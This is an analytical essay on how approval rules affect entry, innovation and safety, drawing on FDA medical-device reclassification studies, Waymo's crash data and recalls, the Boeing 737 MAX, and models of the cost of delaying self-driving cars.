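For now, suppliers compete, and large buyers can use that competition to bargain. Uber also works with Waymo, Wayve and Avride. A small excavator maker has less bargaining power and can hardly afford to validate two systems. Whether it can switch suppliers will depend on how much of its safety case it can keep. Evidence about its brakes, hydraulics and emergency stop should remain useful with a new supplier's network, provided the original contract lets the maker keep the test data.

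## What happens to entry, innovation and safety when approval rules are relaxed?

Comparing Texas with California can't show how much approval rules matter, because the same developers work in both states and the states differ in other ways. Medical devices offer a better test, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has relaxed its rules for some types but not for similar ones. Economists can therefore compare the two groups before and after the change.

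### What approval costs a device maker

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of most Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, only have to register their facilities. Makers of Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, usually have to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Makers of Class III devices, such as coronary stents, generally need clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. Class III contains about 2% of the FDA's product codes.

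The usual cost estimates come from *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (2010), a survey led by Josh Makower. According to MedCity News, the survey found that bringing a low- to moderate-risk product to market cost an average of $31 million, including $24 million for work related to FDA approval. A high-risk product cost an average of $94 million, including $75 million for such work. High-risk devices took 54 months from first contact with the FDA to approval, compared with 11 months in Europe, according to Healthcare Packaging's *US at risk of losing its global leadership in medtech innovation*.

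These figures are weak evidence. They come from a survey of 204 mostly early-stage firms, which reported their own costs. Associations of device makers and venture capitalists sponsored it, and Makower ran a device company and was a partner in a venture capital firm. The FDA had concerns about the survey, which testimony published by the Senate HELP Committee cites. The $75 million may also include trials that a careful firm would run even if they weren't required. But economists have had little else to use. Sertkaya, Jessup and DeVries (2019) found only two studies that estimated costs along the Class III route, including this one.

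### How Rogers measured the effect

Rogers studied two kinds of FDA reclassification. In the first, the FDA moved 12 device types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including soft contact lenses, digital mammography systems and implants for fusing vertebrae. In the second, it moved many Class II types, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing, to Class I in 1996 and 1998. The main analysis leaves out devices that moved from Class III to Class II at companies' request. Patents for those devices jumped in the year of the announcement, which suggests that companies ask for lighter rules when they already have something to sell.

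His method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the effect of a rule change as

*effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)*

where *A* is the outcome for devices whose rules changed, *B* the outcome for comparable devices, and 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after. Suppose patents rise from 8 to 25 a year for the first group and from 8 to 13 for the second. The estimated effect is 12 patents a year, because 5 of the 17 extra patents would probably have appeared anyway.

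The FDA relaxed its rules for different devices in different years, which can distort the comparison. For example, it relaxed the rules for contact lenses in the 1990s and for mammography systems around 2010. If contact lenses were the benchmark for mammography systems, their continuing growth would hide part of the effect of the later change. Rogers therefore built a separate dataset for each change, with its own comparison devices, and combined ("stacked") the datasets to estimate an average effect.

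The study chose comparison devices in three ways. First, it matched each reclassified device type with two others that had similar numbers in the previous five years and never changed class. Second, it used devices for similar conditions, such as extended-wear contact lenses, which stayed in Class III when daily-wear lenses moved out. Third, it used types whose rules the FDA relaxed only after the study period, since these had presumably been close to qualifying earlier. The groups followed similar trends before the changes, which makes the comparison more credible.

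The table gives the results from the matched comparison, which Rogers prefers. All figures are yearly averages per type of device.

| Outcome | Class III to II: before | Class III to II: effect | Class II to I: before | Class II to I: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 (not significant) |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | no data | no data |
| Firms submitting their first device of any type | 0.07 | +0.42 | no data | no data |
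| Established firms submitting their first device of this type | 0.28 | +1.38 | no data | no data |
| New firms filing patents | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.9 (not significant) | 0.21 | −0.4 (not significant) |

### From strict rules to moderate ones

Moving a device from Class III to Class II raised patents by about 140% and submissions to the FDA by about 315%. First-time entry rose by 600%, but from a very low base. A typical device type went from one newcomer every 14 years to one every two years. The low base also makes the percentage sensitive to revisions. Slides of an earlier version of the study, by Rogers, reported a tenfold rise.

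For each newcomer that the change brought in, about three firms with experience of other devices also entered. Newcomers' share of entrants rose only from 20% to about 23%, so lighter rules opened these markets to nearly everyone rather than mainly to start-ups. But among firms that had dealt with the FDA before, submissions rose by about 850% for the least experienced quarter, compared with about 50% for the most experienced.

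Most of the newcomers were independent start-ups. Rogers looked up 20 new makers of spinal implants and found that only one was a subsidiary of a larger company. Over the next 13 years, larger firms bought only two of them. The extra competition did not noticeably lower the price of procedures that used the devices.

The safety results are less reassuring than the summary suggests. The overall rise in serious adverse events could be due to chance, but reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year per device type, which is statistically significant in the matched comparison. The other two comparisons give almost the same increase, but less precisely. With only 12 device types, a real increase in danger could easily fail to reach significance.

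Hospitalisations may have risen because more patients used these devices after they moved from Class III to Class II. Rogers could link only three of the 12 types to insurance records of procedures, too few to calculate the risk per use, so his data can't show whether the reclassification raised it.

### From moderate rules to light ones

Moving a device from Class II to Class I raised the number of new firms by 72%. This figure is based on patents, because makers of Class I devices generally submit nothing to the FDA, so it counts firms that began inventing rather than selling. A different statistical method gives an increase of similar size, but it is not statistically significant.

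Prices of procedures that used the devices also fell. Rogers reports a 32% drop, based on 15 device types, but his estimate is for the logarithm of the price, so his coefficient of −0.32 corresponds to a fall of about 27%.

Surprisingly, serious adverse events also fell relative to the comparison devices, and hospitalisations were 61 to 71% lower than they would otherwise have been. Reported injuries rose for both groups because the FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, the year of the first changes, but they rose much less for the devices with lighter rules. This is why the table can show a fall of 1.8 a year from a starting level of only 0.14.

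A change in reporting at that time could have produced a false result, so Rogers checked reports from other sources, and these fell too. Recalls eventually dropped to about half the level for comparable devices, although the gap appeared only around seven years after the rule change. Serious events per procedure also declined for devices he could link to insurance records.

Rogers attributes the improvement largely to lawsuits. In the early 1990s, courts often accepted FDA clearance as a defence when an injured patient sued the maker of a Class II device. A maker whose device moved to Class I lost that defence and had more reason to prevent injuries. Large firms became over 150% more likely to file patents that mentioned safety. Small firms, whose losses in a lawsuit are limited to their assets, responded less.

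A 1996 Supreme Court ruling complicates this explanation, because it weakened the same defence for Class II devices in general, including some that Rogers used for comparison. But his account is supported by what happened after 2015, when the FDA moved more than 200 further device types from Class II to Class I. Most of their makers could already be sued. Safety neither improved nor noticeably worsened, and the number of new firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years.

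### Old products and new ones

Rogers found that newer types of device tended to become more dangerous after the FDA relaxed the rules, while older types tended to become safer. The dividing line was about 30 years for moves from Class III to Class II, and 63 years for moves from Class II to Class I. He estimated the change in safety from the share of reports that involved serious harm, and measured age from the first patent, clinical study or FDA submission.

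He attributes this to the time engineers and regulators need to discover how a product fails. Once they know, they can write a standard that covers the known failures, and a full review before sale adds little. Until then, testing before sale reveals problems that nobody would have thought to put in a standard.

The exact ages deserve little weight. When Rogers used the number of serious events instead of their share, the link with age was only marginally significant for moves out of Class III and could easily have been due to chance for moves out of Class II. The FDA also chose to reclassify products it already considered fairly safe, so the results don't show what would happen if it relaxed the rules for a product it was worried about.

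### The price of going first

A regulator can also make entry easier without lowering its standards. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first firm in a new category of device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in approval than the firms that followed, which implies waits of about 28 months and 21 months. The data covered approvals from 1977 to 2007, according to an earlier summary of the paper.

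Stern estimated that such a delay costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market, or about $6.6 million at the survey's average of $94 million. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers, which is consistent with their being less able to afford the delay. It could also reflect larger firms' other advantages, such as bigger research departments.

The delay had little to do with how novel the technology was, but it shrank considerably when the FDA published objective guidelines. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* describes the distinction behind this result, between a regulator being unsure how a new product works and a firm being unsure what its application must contain. Guidelines remove the firm's uncertainty even if the device is as complicated as before.

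If the same pattern holds for physical AI, firms have a reason to let a competitor go first. Later air-taxi makers, for example, can learn from Joby's certification without paying for it.

### Four makers or twenty-one

Rogers measured what firms gain from lighter rules, but testing also gives buyers information. Grennan and Town compared coronary stents in the United States and five European countries from 2004 to 2013. The extra evidence American regulators required was mainly about how well a stent worked. On average, 21 manufacturers sold stents in Europe and four in the United States, and doctors could choose from 39 products in Europe compared with 11 in the United States.

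The rules probably account for only part of that gap. Grennan and Town also found more products entering in Europe among the balloons doctors use to widen arteries, even though the two regions had similar requirements for them. The difference was also smaller for doctors, since a typical European hospital used stents from five manufacturers and a typical American one from three.

A stent's published trials typically had 1,313 patients and lasted 28 months in total before it went on sale in the United States, compared with 280 patients and 19 months before it went on sale in Europe. At the Makower survey's estimate of $1.6 million a month, the nine extra months for American approval cost $14.4 million.

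The money spent on trials produced useful information. A stent called CoStar did well in small early trials, but a large American trial showed that it was less effective than existing stents, and its share of the European market collapsed. Doctors learned almost nothing about quality from using stents, because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient received and what happened afterwards.

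Grennan and Town then used a model of the market to estimate how much testing would bring the greatest total benefit to patients, hospitals and makers. The best trial length was at least 16 to 17 months longer than European rules required, and longer trials would have raised the total benefit in Europe by 3 to 7%. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one. European patients also benefited from the stricter American rules. If American regulators had required as little testing as European ones, the total benefit in Europe would have been 6.4% lower.

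In this model, rules that left the United States with about a fifth as many manufacturers as Europe were close to ideal, so a small number of firms isn't enough to show that approval is too strict. But both regions checked that stents were safe, so the study can't show what would happen with weaker safety rules or none. In a summary for LSE's business blog, Grennan and Town warned against applying the results too readily to other products.

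Europe has since tightened its device rules. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026), a review of the results, found that certification now typically takes 19 to 22 months from application. It describes the demand for evidence as determining which firms can take part in the most regulated parts of the market. In surveys, makers also reported moving first launches out of the EU. These findings agree with Rogers's results, but the new rules covered the whole industry at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare against. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing some of the rules, and the effects are not yet visible.

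### From implants to driving software

None of these studies covers vehicles, aircraft or robots. Rogers mentions similar trade-offs in aviation and cars but offers no evidence from either. Helland and Tabarrok's study of small aircraft examined a change in liability, not in approval. Any lesson for physical AI therefore depends on how closely its machines resemble medical devices.

The first difference is **cost**. By the survey's averages, approval makes up about 80% of the cost of a high-risk device, and moving to the lighter class would cut the total from $94 million to $31 million. In the entry model used earlier for truck kits, that cut would raise the number of firms from five to nine. Aurora, by contrast, spent $3.5 billion on research and development in five years. Saving the same $63 million would reduce that by less than 2%, and a $36 billion market would still support only two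 such firms.

Driverless-car developers in Texas would not save even that much, because the state requires little in advance. Lighter approval rules could matter far more for air taxis, whose certification may cost $1 billion to $2 billion. They could also help industrial robot makers in Europe that want to use learned software to protect workers, since these companies would otherwise need a notified body.

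It is also unclear what a moderate rule for driving software would be. The maker of a Class II medical device shows that it is equivalent to an existing one, which is fairly easy for a contact lens because engineers can measure its shape and material. Two neural networks can use the same cameras and get the same average test score but fail to detect different pedestrians. A regulator that accepted the second network because it resembled the first could approve software that fails in ways nobody had tested for.

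Rogers's finding about age is also a reason for caution, but his way of measuring age doesn't suit software. German engineers drove a computer-controlled van along an empty motorway in 1987, so by his method self-driving cars are about 40 years old and ready for lighter rules. Today's end-to-end networks have almost nothing in common with that van, and a major update can introduce failures that didn't exist a week earlier. The relevant measure is how well engineers know the ways the current system can fail. By that standard, a robot arm with a conventional safety scanner is a much better candidate for lighter rules than a robotaxi.

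Liability is also unlikely to make up for relaxed approval rules the way it apparently did for Class II devices in the 1990s. Makers of cars and industrial machines in the United States have no general defence based on regulatory approval, so they wouldn't lose one if the approval disappeared. They are more like device makers in 2015, when lighter rules brought no gain in safety. Those devices were familiar and fairly low-risk, so the absence of harm in 2015 is weak evidence that lighter rules would be safe for robotaxis. Military suppliers are an exception, because less detailed government approval could weaken their protection from lawsuits.

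Rogers suggests making insurance compulsory for small firms, and says regulators might then be able to relax rules earlier in a product's life. For driving software, this depends on whether insurers can judge the evidence.

Driving software also endangers people who did not buy it. Doctors stop buying a stent that turns out to be poor, as they did with CoStar, but a freight company might keep buying a driving system that was cheap and reliable but somewhat more dangerous to cyclists, unless lawsuits or regulators made the company pay for the injuries.

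Robotaxis are much easier to withdraw than stents, which favours lighter checks before sale. Removing an implant requires surgery, whereas an operator can stop a fleet remotely, as NHTSA requires Zoox to be able to do. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2021) analyses how a regulator should combine testing before a product's introduction with withdrawal and liability afterwards.

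Driverless cars, unlike stents, record what happens to them. Grennan and Town estimated that the benefit from stents would rise by 15 to 18% if monitoring after sale produced as much information as trials do, at no cost. A regulator could try to get some of a similar gain by having firms release their vehicles in stages, though frequent software updates would reduce the gain.

The effect of relaxing a rule also depends on how much testing firms would do without it. *Regulating New Product Testing* (Collard-Wexler, Grennan and Steck, 2024) compares firms' own incentives to test with what regulators require, and describes these trade-offs as incompletely understood. Developers of self-driving vehicles have behaved very differently when the law demanded little. Aurora refused to launch until it had finished its safety case, while Uber tested cars in Arizona with software that didn't account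 for pedestrians outside crossings. Relaxing a rule would change little at a company like Aurora but could remove the only check on a company like Uber.

California may eventually provide more direct evidence. Its April 2026 rules ended the ban on heavy self-driving trucks, while developers of self-driving cars could already get permits. An economist could compare the number of truck and car developers before and after the change, much as Rogers compared devices. But this is a single change in one state, the rules for cars changed too, and only a handful of firms build such trucks. If three more firms applied for truck permits next year, an economist couldn't tell whether they did so because of the new rules or because it was a good year for investment.

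## Do demanding safety checks save lives or cost them?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo reports about 180 crashes with injuries over that distance, 82% fewer than the approximately 1,020 it would expect from human drivers. It also reports about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers.

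### How good is the comparison?

Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. They kept only passenger vehicles on surface streets, because Waymo had driven too little on freeways to compare. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes. They also raised the human injury crash rate, because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.8, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

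The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, and it includes drunk drivers and old cars. Newer cars explain little of the gap. In Waymo's insurance study with Swiss Re, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Waymo's cars also sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt. But they also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened, and airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

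The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its researchers counted only the crashes in the companies' reports that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers had, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The 68% is based on 64 crashes, so allowing for chance, the true figure could be between about 60% and 76%.

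| Area | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference, by Waymo's count | Difference in police-reportable crashes, by IIHS's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | not covered |

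The overall results agree well, but the results for individual cities differ. San Francisco has one of the largest reductions in Waymo's figures and one of the smallest in IIHS's. The two columns measure different kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent judgements about which crashes people would report could explain the San Francisco result. The IIHS study covered few miles in Austin. The human benchmark also varies far more between cities than Waymo's crash rate, so a city's percentage reduction depends largely on how dangerous its human drivers are.

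Neither study shows whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars have driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. It would take 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no worse than the human one. Waymo's total is close to that, but it includes a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. The software could hardly have prevented this death, but a comparison that ignores fault has to count it. The low number of serious crashes makes a low death rate likely, unless the software is especially weak in the rare situations that cause deaths.

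Most other American operators can't be compared in this way because they don't publish their mileage. IIHS counted ten police-reportable crashes for Zoox between 2021 and 2024. Human drivers would have had about four per million miles, so Zoox's record would be worse than theirs if it had driven one million miles and far better if it had driven 100 million.

### What the tests missed

Drivers routinely have to stop for school buses with flashing red lights, and the law on this is clear. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to Government Technology. That October, NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025). The school district in Austin documented 19 cases. In one, it wrote, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car and was still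 in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it had done so.

Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. The recall covered software released from 20 August that year until a correction on 5 November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which suggests that an update had introduced the fault or made it worse. But the correction may not have worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. NHTSA is now examining whether the remedy was adequate. The company says it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most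 Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

Closed freeway lanes caused similar trouble. Waymo suspended freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in June, after its cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). After it resumed the rides, its cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November, another Waymo car tried to overtake highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it.

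California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". It let them keep running on city streets, using a power to impose limited penalties that it gained under its April rules. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* explains that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes. On 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. It had no fix, so the remedy for now is to stay off freeways.

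Waymo's excellent crash figures are compatible with both problems because they exclude freeways, and a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to a count of injuries. The seriousness of the freeway incidents is hard to judge because Waymo hasn't published its freeway mileage and nobody has good figures on how often people drive into closed lanes. But the repeated incidents show that a firm with the best safety record in the industry can misjudge whether it has fixed a known fault.

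Waymo has issued other recalls. One in May 2025 covered 1,212 vehicles, and another came after an empty car encountered a flooded road on 20 April 2026. A third came after a collision in which something briefly blocked a car's view of the police officer whose directions it was following. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo had finished updating its cars two weeks before it filed that recall. The number of recalls is a poor measure of danger, because a firm that looks harder for faults will file more recalls.

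### Did the checks make the cars safe?

Waymo tests its cars extensively and they rarely crash, but the testing may not be the reason. Managers who pay for a large safety department may also buy better sensors, hire better engineers and expand more slowly, so their cars might have been nearly as safe with fewer tests. The effect of legally required checks is even harder to establish. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and Austin, where state law has demanded much less than California's. California's rules may still have made Waymo's Texas cars safer, since those cars use software that Waymo developed partly to satisfy California.

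To isolate the effect of a safety check, a regulator would have to vary the check and keep everything else the same. For example, a randomly chosen half of a fleet could run an update as the firm would have released it, while the other half runs a version corrected after an extra outside review. Both halves belong to the same firm and drive the same streets, so a lasting difference in their crash rates would come from the review.

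If the review cut Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles by 50%, each half of the trial would need about 55 million miles of driving for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Waymo's total had been just over 220 million miles at the end of March 2026, according to Quartz, so it drove about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, the trial would take a little over half a year. Detecting a 10% improvement would take about 1.75 billion miles in each half, or about 17 years at the same pace, and Waymo would have replaced the software many times by then.

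The trial also has an ethical problem, because nobody could justify leaving a serious fault in half of the cars once the reviewers knew about it. It would be more practical to record every fault that outside reviewers find and the firm had missed, then use simulation to estimate how many people each would have injured. These estimates would be less certain than a trial's results, but they would show whether the reviews find anything important. Even for medical devices, where economists had many rule changes to study, the safety results were mixed.

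### The Boeing 737 MAX

Long and expensive checks can also fail. The FAA reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX for about five years before approving it in March 2017. Two of the aircraft then crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, and a program called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

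MCAS was conventional software that did what its specification required, but the specification was flawed because it let MCAS act on the reading of a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. Boeing's engineers had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS command and counter it within about four seconds, so they rated the failure as "major" in normal flight. Aviation guidance allows a major failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours, which is 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one.

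Boeing had reasons to doubt that pilots would respond within four seconds. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, which investigated the crashes, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing also tested pilots' reactions without reproducing the sensor failure, which set off several other alarms at once in the real aircraft.

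The FAA was badly placed to notice the mistake. American law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on the agency's behalf, and it had delegated much of the review of MCAS to Boeing. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, and some of the FAA officials responsible for the aircraft didn't know. Boeing was losing orders to a new Airbus and wanted to promise airlines that their 737 pilots would need no simulator training. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the training proved necessary. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change, and it left the system out of the pilots' manual.

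More checks of the same kind would probably not have prevented the crashes, because they would have started from the same hazard rating. Someone independent of Boeing needed to question the rating itself. A driverless truck maker could make the same mistake by building its safety case on the assumption that remote assistants always respond within ten seconds.

The FAA's response to the first crash was also too weak. Its analysts estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later.

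Another year of checks on the 737 MAX would have cost Boeing a lot of money but caused hardly any deaths, because passengers would have flown on older airliners that were already very safe. Delaying self-driving cars can cause deaths if they are safer than human drivers, who would usually do the driving instead.

### What waiting might cost

Nidhi Kalra, a co-author of the RAND study on test miles, and David Groves estimated how many lives could be lost by delaying self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). Their model multiplies the miles driven each year in the US by a death rate, separately for human drivers and self-driving cars. They compared releasing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They repeated the comparison in hundreds of possible futures, which differed in how quickly people adopted the cars, how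 fast the cars improved and how human driving changed.

Early release saved more lives in nearly all of these futures over 15 years, and in all of them over 30. In many cases the difference over 30 years was more than half a million lives. Waymo cites the study to explain why it doesn't wait until its technology is perfect.

Most of those lives can't come from the initial 10% advantage. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, or 1.2 million over 30 years. If self-driving cars drove every mile from the first day and stayed 10% safer, they would save 120,000 lives. The larger figure comes from having much safer cars in wide use sooner. It therefore depends on the assumptions that an earlier release leads to earlier adoption, and that firms would need a long time to make the cars much safer without releasing them.

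### A break-even delay

A simpler calculation shows how much depends on the speed of improvement. Suppose a car would avoid a share *s* of the deaths that human drivers cause over the same miles. Extra checks lasting *D* years would raise that share by *g*. If the firm released the car at once instead, it would discover and fix the same faults after *T* years in traffic. Waiting loses *s* in each of the first *D* years and gains *g* in each of the remaining *T* − *D* years. The two are equal when

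*D = gT / (s + g)*

Suppose a fleet drives a billion miles a year, over which human drivers would kill about 11 people. The car is already twice as safe as human drivers (*s* = 0.5), and the checks would make it four times as safe as them (*g* = 0.25). If the faults would otherwise last three years, the break-even delay is one year. Waiting that year leads to 5.5 more deaths, and the checked car then prevents about 2.7 deaths in each of the next two years compared with the unchecked one. If the firm would find the faults in traffic within six months, checks that took more than two months would cause more deaths than they prevented.

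The safer a car already is, the fewer injuries a delay can prevent. Waymo's cars avoid about 82% of injury crashes, so *g* can't exceed 0.18. Even a check that prevented every remaining injury would be worth waiting for only if it took less than 18% of the time the faults would otherwise last.

Kalra and Groves's figures, 10% and 90% safer than human drivers, give a very different result. If a car released today would stay 10% safer for nine years and then suddenly become 90% safer, it would be worth waiting up to eight years for the better car. If it would improve steadily over those nine years, it would be worth waiting up to four. In that case, waiting saves lives if private testing can produce the better car in three years, but leads to more deaths if it takes six. Kalra and Groves thought that large improvements before release would probably be slow.

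The calculation assumes that the fleet drives the same distance every year, but a new fleet grows. Suppose it would drive 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 billion miles in its first five years. If a one-year delay pushes back the whole sequence, the fleet loses the 10 billion miles of the fifth year. If the cars are twice as safe as human drivers, that means about 55 additional deaths. If the firm instead spends the year building cars and catches up afterwards, the fleet loses only the first 0.1 billion miles, which means about half an additional death. The harm from the same delay can therefore differ a hundredfold, depending on whether proof of safety or something else, such as the supply of vehicles, is holding back the fleet.

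### When early release backfires

An early crash could lead to more deaths than it causes directly if it turned the public against the technology. Suppose an early release has a 10% chance of causing a scandal that delays all self-driving cars by three years. The expected delay is 0.3 years, which would justify delaying the release by up to about three and a half months for checks that removed the risk. Kalra and Groves recognised that public reaction could change their results, but they left it out of their model. Experience so far suggests the damage is mostly limited to the firm responsible. Cruise stopped all its driving after its 2023 crash, while Waymo continued to expand.

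Software that reduces total deaths can also kill people who would have survived with human drivers. Suppose it cuts deaths from 100 to 80, but only 30 of those 80 people would also have died with human drivers. It has saved 70 people and killed 50 who would have lived. Most people would still accept this if they couldn't know which group they would be in, but sometimes they can. Drunk drivers are involved in about 30% of American road deaths. If they drive 1% of the miles, the death rate per mile for everyone else is about 29% below the average. A car 10% safer than average would then be about 27% more dangerous than a sober driver, so a sober driver would be worse off switching to it.

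Waymo's cars are far beyond that point, and pedestrians and cyclists have benefited as well as passengers. Waymo counts 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86% fewer that injure cyclists. But children getting off school buses are a small part of all pedestrians, so a higher risk to them could easily go unnoticed in the pedestrian total.

Finally, a firm may be able to improve its cars without carrying the public in them. Suppose each car drives 50,000 miles a year and enters a closed freeway lane once every 500,000 miles. A fleet of 50 test cars would do this about five times a year, and a specialist at the wheel could take over each time. A fleet of 1,000 driverless cars would do it 100 times a year, which would give engineers far more to learn from but put road workers at risk. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel during the ban. But its normal procedure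 before entering a new market already includes closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), and its cars still drove into construction zones after the company had recalled them for doing so.
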